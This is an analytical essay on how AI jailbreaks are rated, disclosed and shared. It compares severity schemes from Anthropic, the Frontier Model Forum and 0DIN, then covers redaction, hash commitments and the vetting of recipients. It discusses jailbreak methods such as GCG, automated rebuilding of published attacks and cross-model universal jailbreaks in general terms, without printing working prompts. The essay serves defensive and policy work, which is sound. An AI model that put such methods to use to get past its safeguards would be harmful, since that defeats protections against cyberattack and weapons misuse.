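Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4j, a logging component used in many Java programs. The flaw became public in December 2021. Anthropic imagines someone jailbreaking a model and getting it to find Log4Shell, and asks how serious the jailbreak would be at different times.

A jailbreak that gets a model to point out the Log4Shell flaw would be rated differently in December 2021 and today, even though the model's behaviour is essentially the same. Anthropic assumes that no other tool or model could find the flaw in December 2021. The jailbreak would have given an attacker something valuable that was unavailable elsewhere, so its capability gain is high. Today, every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the attacker gains nothing and the grader stops at CJS-0.

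The example also shows why graders need some discretion. If the technique found only Log4Shell, it would score zero for breadth because it worked on a single vulnerability, even though that vulnerability was present in an enormous number of systems. Graders could still raise a level under the rule for severe individual outputs.

A CJS rating therefore needs a date, and preferably a list of the tools the grader used for comparison. Graders are not allowed to lower the level given by the sum, but a new assessment against better public tools can produce a smaller sum.

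Rating each jailbreak by what it adds to the help attackers can already get can understate the danger of several jailbreaks together. Suppose three companies sell equally capable models and someone finds a universal jailbreak for each. The grader of the first jailbreak notes that attackers can get the same help from the other two models, and scores its capability gain at zero. The graders of the second and third do the same. Each rating fairly measures what that jailbreak adds, given the others. But attackers now have three ways of getting dangerous help, and none of the jailbreaks is rated above CJS-0.

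To avoid this, the companies would need to agree on whether help available only through another jailbreak counts as "widely available". Anthropic's draft includes other publicly deployed models in the baseline but does not settle that point. This matters because Timm and colleagues could find universal jailbreaks for Grok and Gemini cheaply.

### The Frontier Model Forum's framework

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI in 2023, released version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework in 2026. Kumari's *Explained* describes the framework's aim as a common method for measuring the severity of attempts to bypass a model's cybersecurity safeguards. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* reports that the Forum is taking comments until 21 December and that it advises against relying on the framework in the meantime.

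The Forum rates a jailbreak from 0 to 3 on each of four factors. Capability gain and capability scope determine severity, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery determine likelihood. Severity and likelihood together give a final rating from low to critical.

| Forum rating | What 0 means | What 3 means | Main difference from Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No improvement on existing models or tools | Performs cyberattacks about as well as the model would without safeguards | Anthropic's top score depends on help to experts and the consequences of misuse |
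| Capability scope | Works for one action or target and cannot be adapted | Works across at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack without redesign | Anthropic also counts individual targets and tasks |
| Ease of deployment | Needs continual steering by someone highly skilled | A novice can automate an attack with little effort | Very similar |
| Ease of discovery | Needs heavy spending, privileged access or specialised infrastructure | Anyone can look it up and use it | Anthropic also gives zero when a trusted reporter keeps the technique confidential |

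Tom's Hardware calls the two proposals strikingly similar. It notes that Anthropic is a founding member of the Forum and, though this is unconfirmed, may have helped write the new framework.

Capability gain also has a special role in the Forum's framework, where it sets both a ceiling and a floor for the rest of the rating. The ceiling prevents a jailbreak that offers nothing new from being rated as serious just because it is popular. The floor presumably ensures that a jailbreak which gives attackers a great deal doesn't get a trivial rating just because it is hard to find. Anthropic's minimum instead comes from the sum of all four axes.

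Tom's Hardware gives the example of a distributed denial-of-service attack, which knocks a website offline by flooding it with traffic. Attackers can already buy these attacks on the black market, so a jailbreak that only provides another one has no capability gain. The rating can go up if the jailbreak allows a better attack than the attacker could have bought. The Forum stresses that a zero does not mean the jailbreak is harmless, and the developer should still deal with it under its usage policies and normal security procedures.

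The two ends of the capability-gain rating use different baselines. A zero means the jailbroken model is no better than other tools, while a 3 means it is as good as the same model without safeguards. A jailbreak that completely removes the safeguards from an old, weak model seems to fit both descriptions. The ceiling suggests that it should be rated zero, and the final version ought to make that explicit.

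Both schemes cover only cybersecurity, so a finder who gets a model to explain how to make a nerve agent can't use either to rate the jailbreak. Neither scheme appears to give points for a jailbreak that works on several developers' models, although such a jailbreak leaves more systems exposed and takes more people to fix.

An older scheme does count this. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from a bug bounty programme for AI models, computes a score out of 10:

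Score = 10 × (0.25 V + 0.15 M + 0.30 R + 0.30 F)

V is the share of tested vendors that the technique affects, and M is the share of tested models. R is the share of harmful subjects that someone can adapt the technique to, and F measures the quality of the output. In its worked example, 0DIN gives a score of 6.95 to a technique that affects 3 of 5 vendors and 7 of 10 models, works on 2 of 3 subjects and produces output with an average fidelity of 80%.

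Reach across vendors and models makes up 40% of this score. But the formula has no term for uplift, so a jailbreak that gets five companies' models to repeat something from an encyclopaedia could get a very high score. It also has no term for how easily an attacker could obtain the technique, so publishing it leaves the score unchanged. The newer schemes account for both factors, though the second causes some problems.

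### Publishing changes the rating

Publishing a jailbreak can raise its severity rating even though the model has not changed. A technique that took months of specialist work and that its finder has reported only to the developer scores zero for discoverability on Anthropic's scale. If the finder posts it online the next day, it gets the maximum score for discoverability, and its total may move into a higher band. On the Forum's scale, its ease of discovery can rise from 0 to 3.

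This makes sense as a measure of present danger. Log4Shell shows how quickly attackers can take up a public technique. Dark Reading's *How Risky Is the Log4J Vulnerability?* reports that Kenna Security counted 46 probably successful exploitations on Saturday 11 December 2021 and 28,313 on the following Thursday. A developer with a public jailbreak and a secret one in its queue should usually start with the public one.

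Rating a jailbreak as more severe once it is public gives finders a reason to publish, which a scheme meant to reduce harm shouldn't do. Suppose two people find equally dangerous jailbreaks, and one reports privately while the other posts on social media. The private report gets a lower rating and may wait longer for a fix. If the developer is slow, the finder can move it up the queue by publishing it.

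Anthropic's wording also conflates secrecy with difficulty. A jailbreak "so easy to find that it might as well be public" gets the highest score, while one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets zero. An easily found jailbreak that the reporter keeps confidential fits both descriptions. The highest score would be more sensible, because the reporter's silence gives little protection if others will soon find the technique. The Forum's version avoids this contradiction, at least at the bottom of the scale, because its zero depends on how hard the technique is to find.

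People can also measure the cost of finding a jailbreak. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* estimates this cost for whole models, not individual techniques, but a developer could use the estimates as a starting point. A confidential jailbreak for a model that costs $58 to break by random search should not get a zero for discoverability merely because its finder is trustworthy.

A better approach would be to rate each jailbreak twice, once for the danger it poses now and once for the danger it would pose if it were public. The developer needs the first rating to decide what to fix today. The second shows how bad a leak would be, and therefore how carefully everyone should handle the report. A finder deciding whether to publish needs both, because the difference between them is roughly the danger that publication would add. If a technique is already easy to find, that difference will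 be small, and publishing it will do less harm.

Rating a jailbreak twice would also keep a private report from looking unimportant. A developer could base its deadline for a fix on the higher rating and still deal first with attacks already under way.

### Lessons from software scores

Both schemes are modelled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which has rated the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10 for about two decades. CVSS gave software makers and their customers a common vocabulary, but many organisations used the score alone to decide which flaws to fix first, which worked badly.

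Resilient Cyber cites research which found that prioritising flaws by CVSS severity was no better than picking them at random. The score describes how bad a flaw could be in theory. It does not account for whether attackers are using the flaw, whether they can reach a company's affected machine, or what they would find there. Log4Shell already had the maximum CVSS score, 10.0, at the start of the week in which exploitation grew so quickly, so the score could not rise to reflect that growth.

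Security specialists responded by building separate tools for these questions. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System estimates the probability that someone will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. According to Resilient Cyber, organisations using it can reduce risk by the same amount with an eighth of the repair work. With a third scheme, Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization, organisations answer a series of questions to decide what to do about a flaw. The US cybersecurity agency CISA now uses this scheme in place of CVSS to set repair requirements for federal agencies.

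Anthropic and the Forum both consider how easily attackers could obtain and use a jailbreak, but they fold this into a single rating. An extremely harmful jailbreak that is nearly impossible to find can therefore get the same total as a much less harmful one that is widely available online. A developer would want to respond to them differently, so anyone who passes on a rating should also pass on the four scores.

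Neither scheme gives much weight to where the model is running. Resilient Cyber notes that the same jailbreak can do more damage when the model can act on a company's production systems than when it is a customer-service chatbot. The developer often can't see how its customers have connected the model, so customers would have to adjust the rating themselves. Resilient Cyber expects that most won't, because most never adjusted their CVSS scores.

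Scores for individual weaknesses also don't reflect what attackers can do by combining them. SC Media's *Stop patching by score* gives the example of two flaws in Cisco equipment. The first let an outsider create an account on the device, and the second let the holder of that account take complete control. The second flaw's CVSS score of 7.2 was accurate for that flaw alone but didn't show defenders that it completed the attack. Anthropic allows graders to raise a jailbreak's level for this reason, but they can do so only if they know about the other weaknesses, and often only the developer does.

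### Who should do the grading

The developer is in many ways best placed to grade a jailbreak, because it can run the technique against a version of the model without safeguards and see whether other reports describe the same weakness. But it also has the most to gain from a low grade, since a high one can mean urgent work, bad publicity and, after June 2026, possible government restrictions that force the product off the market. Anthropic receives reports about Fable 5 through a programme on the bug bounty platform HackerOne and reviews them itself.

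The rule against lowering a score does little to stop a developer from dismissing a report, because it applies only after someone has chosen the scores. Capability gain is the axis that requires the most judgement, and a score of zero there ends the process. A developer can therefore dismiss a report just by establishing that attackers could have got the same help elsewhere. Anthropic made essentially this argument about Amazon's report in June, and in July it published a scale under which the argument, if accepted, is enough to dismiss a report.

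Uplift is still a sound criterion, because it separates dangerous jailbreaks from embarrassing ones. Stamos and his co-signatories reached the same conclusion about Amazon's report. But outsiders should be able to repeat the comparison. A developer that claims zero uplift could name the models it tested, describe the tasks and the number of attempts, and give the full material to a trusted evaluator, without publishing the jailbreak.

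Finders, by contrast, may be tempted to rate a flaw too high, because a critical rating brings attention and may bring more money where a bounty depends on severity. Infosecurity Magazine's *Java4Shell Vulnerability Allows Remote Attacks on Major Java Apps* reports a recent software case in which Oracle scored a flaw in the Java platform 8.1 (high), while Calif, the security firm that found it, scored it 9.2 (critical). The two used different versions of CVSS, so the gap doesn't prove bias on either side, but it shows that even a mature scoring system with published rules can produce two official-looking scores for the same flaw. Other researchers then pointed out that the flaw was hard to exploit and affected only certain processors.

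A government could also grade jailbreaks, and the United States has the staff to do it at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce. Anthropic says that CAISI tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. But the government had imposed export controls on the model while the old safeguards were in place. CAISI may be able to judge a jailbreak, but its rating would help only if the officials who decide how to respond wait for it. The government is also setting up a vulnerability clearinghouse, which Axios expects to triage jailbreak reports.

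Resilient Cyber recommends giving the scale to an independent standards group, such as the software security organisation OWASP, because companies that own the rules for judging their own products will struggle to persuade others to trust the results. OWASP is already developing a scoring system for AI vulnerabilities in general. The author discloses that he is a founding member of that project, which gives him an interest in the recommendation, but the argument holds for any group the developers don't control. The Forum doesn't solve the problem because its members are the developers.

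Independent ownership of the rules would not settle who applies them to a particular report. The finder could propose scores for breadth and ease of weaponization, which he knows from using the technique. The developer could supply the test results for capability gain, and an outside evaluator could decide that score if the finder and developer disagree. This would take longer than letting the developer grade alone, so the developer should begin work on any plausible report of a severe jailbreak before the grade is final. Anthropic makes a narrower commitment to begin deploying preliminary mitigations for the most severe class of jailbreaks immediately after it confirms their severity.

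Neither scheme specifies the rating at which government officials should restrict a model, or the evidence they should have first. If the CJS scale had existed on 12 June, Anthropic and the administration could have argued about the score for capability gain instead of about whether the jailbreak was serious. They would still have needed to agree on whether a model should stay available while they assessed the jailbreak.

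## How much detail to publish

A finder who discloses a jailbreak publicly must choose how much to reveal. Details that let strangers check the claim usually also help attackers rebuild the jailbreak. The table lists the common choices, from least to most revealing.

| What the finder publishes | What a reader can verify | What a defender can use | What an attacker can rebuild |
|---|---|---|---|
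| A statement that a jailbreak exists | Nothing, unless a trusted third party confirms it | A reason to look for the flaw | Almost nothing |
| Success rates | Whether the figures are consistent, but not whether they are true | A guide to which models and subjects need work | None of the method, though the rates show which model to attack |
| The class of weakness | Whether a version of their own works, if they are skilled | A direction for tests and defences | A version of their own, if they are skilled |
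| Redacted examples | Roughly how the model behaved | The general shape of the attack | Anything they can fill in themselves |
| A summary, with full material on request | Approved recipients can repeat the test, and everyone else relies on them | Everything, once approved | No more than the summary allows, unless a recipient leaks |
| Everything, after a fix | All the material, though the fixed model no longer responds as it did | Everything | The whole attack, for use on models that nobody has fixed |

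Even success rates can help attackers, because a ranking of models by resistance shows which are easiest to attack. FAR.AI still named the four models in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. By contrast, the MLCommons consortium removed the systems' names from the results of its *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, an early test of how well AI systems resist jailbreaks. Readers could see that there was a problem, but customers could not tell which products had it.

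Redaction can apply to the model's answer or to the attack. In *Unvalidated Trust*, a study of 41 recurring weaknesses in language models, Schwarz (2025) redacted the answers. Where a model had produced something close to malware, Schwarz replaced system calls, file paths and credential locations with placeholders but kept the steps in order, so readers can see that the model wrote a structured program and not a vague outline. A good programmer could probably fill in many of the blanks, so the placeholders mainly stop people who couldn't have written the program themselves.

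In 2026, a researcher who had found a universal jailbreak described it publicly but redacted the attack itself. The researcher reported results from 23 models, including the effect of removing each part of the prompt in turn, but identified the parts in those results only by number. Readers learned that removing one part made the attack much less successful on nearly all the models tested this way, but not what that part was. The researcher offered a fuller private report to developers and government institutes.

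### Two-tier release and hash commitments

In a two-tier release, the author publishes one set of material and keeps a restricted set for people with a reason to see it. Schwarz published the test procedure, the sanitised prompts, the scoring rules and summary figures. The restricted set contains full transcripts, which peer reviewers can see in confidence and affected developers can use to repair their models.

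Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) withheld much more in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*. They did not reveal which attacks they used, the resulting prompts or the code. They published the scoring rules and the measured error rates of the AI system that judged the responses, but not its component models, instructions or thresholds. Authorised auditors and researchers can request the rest. They mention only one review of the attack code, by an MLCommons member organisation, so it wasn't fully independent.

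The two policies also differ in what they give developers. Schwarz gives affected developers the unredacted record. Maple and colleagues think developers should learn in general terms how their models fail but not see the test prompts, because they could train on those prompts and raise their scores without making their models more secure. Withholding the prompts is sensible for a test that people will run again, but it would be a bad rule for someone reporting a single dangerous jailbreak, since the developer needs a working prompt to confirm the fix.

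People who see only the public set can't tell whether the author later changes the restricted one. A cryptographic commitment makes such changes detectable. The author runs the withheld file through a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, and publishes the string. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a 64-character string. For "hello" the string begins 2cf24dba, and for "Hello" it begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, or to recover an unpredictable file from its hash.

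Suppose a finder reports a prompt privately on 1 March and posts its hash the same day on a website that records dates reliably. On 1 June, after a fix, the finder publishes the prompt. Anyone can hash the published text and compare the result with the hash posted in March. If they match, the finder had this exact prompt by 1 March.

The match does not prove that the prompt ever worked or that the finder wrote it. The finder could also have posted fifty hashes in March and revealed only the prompt that later looked most impressive. Until the finder reveals the file, readers cannot tell from the hash whether the file contains a prompt at all. To establish that the prompt worked, someone readers trust has to run it while the model is still vulnerable.

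Anyone with a large collection of jailbreaks can identify a short prompt by hashing each one and looking for a match, so the author should add a long random string to the file before hashing it. Hashing each prompt separately also lets the author show a developer a single prompt to check against its hash, without revealing the others.

Schwarz offers reviewers and affected developers a cryptographic hash of the restricted archive, so that auditors can confirm that everyone received the same data. Publishing the hash would take almost no effort and would let later readers make the same check if they gained access to the archive.

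### Can someone rebuild a method from its description?

Withholding prompts or code achieves little if an attacker can reconstruct them from the published description. The best evidence on this comes from *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system in which one AI model reads a jailbreak paper and plans an implementation, a second writes the code, and a third checks the code against the plan. The system rebuilt 30 published attacks in an average of 28 minutes each, with no person writing code. On average, the rebuilt attacks succeeded about as often as the papers had reported, although individual results ranged from 16 percentage points lower to 20 points higher.

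The system could also consult the original code for 22 of the attacks, but had only the paper for the other eight. The success rates for those eight ranged from 11.8 points below the published figure to 2 points above it, averaging about 4.5 points below. For these attacks, withholding the code would have given little protection against someone with access to capable coding models.

The team also rebuilt five attacks twice, once from the paper alone and once with the original code as well. The average success rate was 66.5% without the code and 86.3% with it, compared with 77.0% in the original papers. Two of the simpler attacks gained only about 5 percentage points from the code, but one complicated attack gained 48.6. The comparison probably exaggerates the usual benefit of having the code, because the team chose the five partly from attacks whose rebuilt versions had improved most on the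 published results.

None of this shows that redaction fails. The system copied prompt templates word for word from papers that had printed them, so Fang and colleagues tested whether a machine can follow complete instructions, not whether it can work out missing details. A paper that names only the class of weakness, or leaves out how the parts fit together, gives anyone trying to reproduce the attack much less to work with. FAR.AI's random combinations of public techniques did far worse than an expert's, which also suggests that the omitted details can be valuable.

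Old attacks can also remain useful against newer models. Fang and colleagues' 30 attacks had an average success rate of 29.5% on GPT-5.1, a model released after most of them were published, with individual rates from 0% to 94%. A finder can't assume a published method is harmless just because it is a year or two old.

The system's speed changes an older argument for releasing code. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (2025), which offers guidance to language-technology researchers, recommends releasing demonstration code where appropriate, on the grounds that malicious hackers will always find time to rebuild an attack, while defenders are short of time and need clear resources. If a machine can rebuild most attacks in under an hour, withholding the code does less to stop attackers, but defenders also have less need for its release. The argument remains strong for complicated attacks,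 where the original code made a large difference, though releasing that code would help attackers too.

### What researchers released and why

In *JailbreakBench*, Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) created a public archive of jailbreak prompts and the models' responses. They showed it to leading AI companies before releasing it. They argued that the code for most attacks was already public, that search engines could supply most of the information the prompts extracted, and that developers could make models safer by training them on the archive.

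The first argument was strong at the time, because withholding old jailbreak prompts did little once other people could run the program that produced them. The 2023 paper by Zou and colleagues on transferable attacks introduced the automated attack GCG. Chao and colleagues cite that paper as an example of the field's reluctance to release jailbreak prompts, yet they could run GCG with default settings, generate new prompts and add them to their archive.

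The argument about search engines is weaker. It covers only the answers in the archive, which come from a fixed set of 100 harmful requests, but an attacker can often reuse a jailbreak with a different request. It may also stop holding as models improve, because a prompt that extracted nothing new from a 2024 model might extract something dangerous from a more capable one.

After the release, the success rate of the archived GCG prompts on OpenAI's GPT models fell to about 5%, probably because of safety patches. Publication may not have caused the improvement, since AI companies had seen the prompts beforehand and private notice alone might have been enough. Publication also leaves the prompts available to people attacking models that nobody can patch. Another attack in the archive succeeded on 90% of requests to Llama 2, an open-weight model, and people who downloaded that model can still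 run it.

Chao and colleagues argued for open archives on the grounds that developers can train on them, and Maple and colleagues object to them for the same reason. A model trained on known prompts will resist those prompts, but only a test with prompts the developer hasn't seen can show whether it resists others. MLCommons handles this in its general safety benchmark by using a public set of prompts for practice and a private set for the official test. The same arrangement might suit jailbreaks.

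In their own release, Maple and colleagues treated every decision as irreversible, because nobody can recall a published result. They considered the worst realistic harm from each item, not the typical harm, and asked among other things whether the material has any lawful use and whether attackers mainly lack information or physical materials. Their attacks all came from earlier papers, practitioners' reports and community submissions, so they were mainly withholding their selection of attacks. All eight models they tested were open-weight, so they could not count on a later fix.

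They therefore treat two very serious subjects differently. For weapons capable of mass casualties, they expect never to publish anything more detailed than results averaged across all the models. They do expect to publish a result for each model on child sexual exploitation in future, because child-safety experts told them this would help organisations that respond to abuse.

For now they withhold each model's results on each subject, because they can't give reliable margins of error. The AI system that judges responses makes too many mistakes, and the test has only 24 original prompts per subject. If a model responded unsafely to 20% of requests, 24 independent prompts would give a margin of error of about 16 percentage points either way, even with a perfect judge. A developer could lose a lot of business over a difference that was mostly due to chance.

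*ADVERSA* is a much smaller study, with 15 conversations, four of which ended in a jailbreak. Its author withheld the prompts but told no developer before publication, on the grounds that the techniques were widely known and the study had found no new technical vulnerability. That is a poor reason for not telling the developers, because a technique can be familiar to researchers and still work on a particular product. Three of the jailbreaks succeeded on the first attempt with the highest possible score, and a private report would have taken little effort and given the developers exact test cases.

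The study also announces the release of the AI model that its author trained to write attacks. The model needs expensive hardware and sometimes refuses or loses track of its task, but someone who can run it may not need the withheld prompts, because it can write new ones. A single decision covering both the prompts and the attacking model would have made more sense.

The finder who numbered the parts of a universal jailbreak faced a similar situation, since earlier papers had already described every technique in the prompt. But this finder began reporting the jailbreak in September 2025 to developers that had a channel for reports, and published only a limited account the following year. The finder worried that even this account might let someone rebuild the attack. By then, another person had independently produced and published a similar jailbreak. That made secrecy less valuable, but it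 did not make the original prompt safe to publish.

### Reproducibility and peer review

Chao and colleagues complain that other researchers can't reproduce much jailbreak research because its authors withhold prompts, use private code or test commercial models that keep changing. Publishing the prompts solves only part of this problem. The GCG prompts in their own archive stopped working on most requests to the GPT models, so a researcher who runs them later would get a different result even if the original was correct. The archive still preserves the prompts and responses, so readers can judge whether the authors scored them fairly.

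ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a Canadian government publication by members of an international network for AI evaluation, advises evaluators to provide enough information for people to understand, trust and responsibly use the results. A summary can be enough for people to understand the results, but trusting them is harder when only the author has seen the evidence. Confidential appendices let peer reviewers check a claim before publication, but readers who doubt it later need a way to have it rechecked. Asking the author may not work if they have changed jobs or don't want to help a critic. An institution that keeps the restricted material is more dependable, though it still has to decide who gets access.

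Researchers who withhold material should still help defenders, but many apparently do not. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) reviewed 54 papers on AI agents that carry out cyberattacks, half of which released their code or prompts and half of which withheld them. The review found no other concrete countermeasure in the papers that withheld material. Even counting general advice to defenders, only 26% of these offered any countermeasures, a smaller share than among the papers that released material. The reviewed papers concern hacking agents, not jailbreaks specifically, but withholding a jailbreak prompt likewise does nothing to fix the model.

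Peer review did not seem to make disclosure more careful. All the papers in that review that coordinated disclosure of a vulnerability or put conditions on access to their material were in its preprint group. However, the preprints also released code or other material more often (68%, compared with 40% of the peer-reviewed papers). The differences between the groups may reflect the kinds of work in each, so they don't show that reviewers discourage careful disclosure.

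*NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* recommends that authors contact affected parties 60 to 90 days before publication and say in the paper that they did. For open-weight models, authors should try to alert the developer or hosting platform. Those who withhold code should explain why and consider whether to publish the attack at all.

A paper can say that its authors notified developers and still leave out the most important information. *Automated jailbreak attack targeting multiple defense strategies* (2026) says that its authors sent technical reports to OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic on 21 January 2026. Disclosure was still under way when they submitted the paper, yet its "Open Science" appendix provides a database of attack features and prompt templates so that others can reproduce the work. Reviewers could ask whether each developer has replied, whether the templates still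 work, and whether the authors will delay releasing them until the developers have had time to act.

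## Choosing and vetting recipients

Withholding part of a jailbreak from the public only helps if the people who do receive that part keep it to themselves. The affected developer is the obvious first recipient, because nobody else can fix a hosted model. The finder then has to choose among other developers, government testers, academics, journalists and strangers who write in asking for the full version. Most finders have no staff to help vet these people and no way to run a background check.

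### What makes a recipient trustworthy

A trustworthy recipient means well, needs the material, can keep it secure, and is under no pressure or legal duty to pass it on. People tend to think first about intent, which is the hardest of these for an outsider to judge.

Need is easier to judge, because the finder can ask what the recipient plans to do with the material and whether something less sensitive would be enough. An official deciding whether to warn the public, for example, may need only the results and confirmation from someone reliable. If a recipient can't explain why a summary wouldn't be enough, they probably don't need the full material.

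A recipient that intends to keep a jailbreak private may still leak it by accident. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access* that Anthropic inadvertently made public a draft blog post about Claude Mythos in March 2026, before it had announced the model. The draft described Mythos as far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities, so Anthropic had good reason to keep it private. A finder can reasonably ask even a reputable recipient where it will store a jailbreak and how many of its staff will be able to open the file.

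A recipient can pass these three tests and still fail the fourth if the law requires it to report what it learns. Suppose a cross-model jailbreak also works on a Chinese company's model. The company's safety team wants to fix the weakness, needs the method to check its model, and would keep the method on a machine with no internet connection. But since September 2021, Chinese rules have required makers of network products to report flaws in them to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. The rules deal with conventional security flaws, and it is unclear whether a jailbreak counts as one. If officials decide it does, the team has to report the jailbreak to the ministry, even if it promised the finder to keep it secret.

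In late 2021 an Alibaba Cloud engineer discovered Log4Shell, and the company told the foundation that maintains Log4j, in line with coordinated disclosure. The ministry then suspended a cybersecurity partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not also promptly told the government. Microsoft has since limited what some Chinese firms receive through its partner programme for security companies.

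Recipients may be legally required to share what they receive. A court can order a company to produce documents, a public university may have to answer freedom-of-information requests, and an employment contract may entitle an employer to whatever its staff learn at work. The finder should ask who could compel the recipient to hand the material over. An honest recipient can answer without taking offence, because the question is about their circumstances rather than their character.

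### What credentials can show

Finders and companies can't observe trustworthiness directly, so they look at identity, employer, publications, referrals and signed agreements. Each of these helps show whether a recipient passes some of the four tests but is weak evidence on the others.

Verifying a recipient's identity gives the finder someone to hold responsible if the material leaks, and makes it harder for a rejected applicant to try again under another name. It does not show what the recipient intends to do, and a determined attacker can use a stolen identity or recruit someone with a clean record. Identity checks also exclude people who work under pseudonyms, including some of the most capable. Pliny the Liberator, also known as Pliny the Prompter, agreed to take part in VentureBeat's *An interview with the most prolific jailbreaker of ChatGPT* only under a pseudonym.

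An established organisation has security advantages because it can provide secure computers, a legal department and a manager to call if something goes wrong. But it also has obligations to shareholders, clients and governments, and vetters can learn little from its name about the particular employee who opens the file. An independent researcher may have fewer conflicting duties yet look much riskier on an application form.

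Publications show that someone understands the subject, but they are poor evidence that the author can keep a secret, since a researcher's career depends on publishing. Relying on publications also favours people with conventional training. Pliny told VentureBeat that he had begun jailbreaking LLMs about nine months before the interview and had never jailbroken anything before that, so a panel that required several years of published work would have rejected him.

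Referrals can reveal what a CV leaves out, because colleagues know how someone has handled sensitive material before. Latent Space's *Jailbreaking AGI* describes how BT6, Pliny's hacking collective, vets its members for skill and integrity. This kind of vetting works best among people who have worked together and less well for newcomers. Members of a close group may also all trust the same wrong person. Personal contacts matter in dealing with developers too. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say they have had to contact acquaintances on the relevant teams to get attention for their findings, which most researchers cannot do.

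A signed agreement gives an honest recipient clear rules and gives the other party grounds to sue if the recipient breaks them. But demanding terms can make the pool of applicants worse, because they put off honest people more than malicious ones, who will sign anything. ITPro's *Apple’s new iPhone bug-hunting scheme branded a “poison pill”* describes a programme in which Apple lent special iPhones to security researchers. Participants could not discuss a flaw with anyone else until a date set by Apple, which had not committed to any timetable, and many researchers objected. Similarly, Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote someone who was interested in OpenAI's biology bounty for GPT-5.5 but thought that signing an NDA was "a lot to ask".

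Reputation can sometimes take the place of formal checks. During the dispute over Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic gave Katie Moussouris the jailbreak report to appraise, according to an *Atlantic* article quoted by Willison (2026). Her long career in vulnerability disclosure was good evidence of skill and discretion. She said Anthropic was not paying her, which removed one reason to doubt her conclusions. But the administration attacked the politics of an outside researcher whom Anthropic had consulted. When a report is shared for a second opinion, the people who will act on that opinion also have to accept the reviewer. Anthropic and the government might have avoided part of the argument by choosing the reviewer together.

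### Why a low share of bad recipients is not enough

Screening can stop most malicious applicants and still be likely to let some through. Suppose that 1,000 people ask a finder for a jailbreak and 20 of them are malicious. The finder's screening stops 90% of the malicious applicants, which leaves two who get the jailbreak, and wrongly rejects 20% of the honest ones. These numbers are invented, but they describe a fairly good screening process.

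Of the 1,000 applicants, 784 of the 980 honest ones and, on average, 2 of the 20 malicious ones pass vetting. About 786 people therefore receive the jailbreak, and about 0.25% of them are malicious, compared with 2% of the applicants.

However, the finder needs to stop all 20. If each malicious applicant has an independent 10% chance of getting through, the chance of stopping every one is 0.9^20, or about 12%. **The chance that at least one malicious applicant receives the jailbreak is therefore about 88%.**

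The share of malicious recipients is the more useful figure when each person can do only limited harm. If the 786 people had received accounts on a less restricted model, the developer would have about two malicious users to look for, and could ban them. A jailbreak, however, is text that anyone can copy, so one malicious recipient can use it, sell it or post it for everyone, even if the other 785 are honest.

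Giving the jailbreak to fewer people helps a great deal. The table shows the results when the finder picks recipients at random from the applicants who pass screening.

| People who receive the jailbreak | Average share who are malicious | Chance that at least one is malicious |
|---|---|---|
| 786 (everyone who passes) | 0.25% | 88% |
| 200 | 0.25% | 40% |
| 50 | 0.25% | 12% |
| 10 | 0.25% | 2.5% |

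The share is the same in every row, so a programme that reported only the share would make all four groups look equally safe. To reach a 12% risk while still admitting everyone who passed, the finder would need screening that stopped about 99.4% of malicious applicants instead of 90%. For a finder working alone, choosing 50 people is much easier than building a screening process that good.

Picking the 50 applicants with the best credentials might let in fewer malicious applicants than picking at random, or more. It would probably exclude amateurs with bad intentions, but an intelligence service can give its applicant an excellent CV. The calculation also assumes that the malicious applicants succeed or fail independently. If all 20 worked for one organisation and used the same false references, they might all pass or all fail. The chance of admitting any would then be only 10%, but if the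 finder admitted one, they would admit all 20.

Staged release reduces the risk without permanently excluding the other applicants. If the finder gives the jailbreak to 50 people before the developer fixes it and to the other 736 afterwards, the chance that a malicious applicant gets it while the model is still vulnerable falls from 88% to 12%. At least one of the later recipients will probably be malicious, but by then the technique should be much less useful, except against other models with the same weakness. The finder can also describe the class of weakness to everyone who passes vetting and give a working prompt only to those who need one for a particular task.

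Screening also turns away honest people. In this example, it rejects 196 honest applicants to stop 18 malicious ones, or about 11 for each. If the finder relies on employers and publications, independent researchers will be overrepresented among the honest applicants rejected, and one of them might have worked out a better defence.

None of this screening detects honest people who are careless. A small group helps there too, because fewer people can lose the file.

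### How existing programmes choose people

Companies already vet outsiders for several purposes. OpenAI and Anthropic run bug bounties for jailbreaks related to CBRN weapons. A researcher has to apply, be accepted and sign an NDA before submitting anything. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that a researcher who is turned away or won't accept the terms has no safe way to report such a jailbreak directly to the developer.

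A company has good reason to vet bounty applicants if it gives them permission to probe for dangerous answers. But someone who already has a jailbreak will still have it after the company rejects their application. Refusing to read the report doesn't protect anyone, and it may lead a frustrated finder to publish. A company can accept reports from anybody and still choose carefully whom it tells about other people's findings. Anthropic, for example, accepts reports of cyber jailbreaks for Fable 5 from anyone.

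Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a future clearinghouse to accredit everyone who submits a jailbreak, using know-your-customer checks like those banks run on new clients. A single accreditation could save researchers from applying to each company separately. But requiring accreditation before reading a report would turn away pseudonymous finders without improving security. The clearinghouse could instead require it only before paying a reward or sharing restricted material.

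Other programmes give selected users a less restricted model. Security professionals often need to do things that look like attacks, such as writing exploit code to test a client's systems at its request. Anthropic says this work differs from crime in who does it and under what authorisation, and that a classifier cannot establish either from a request alone. Fable 5 therefore blocks such work for now.

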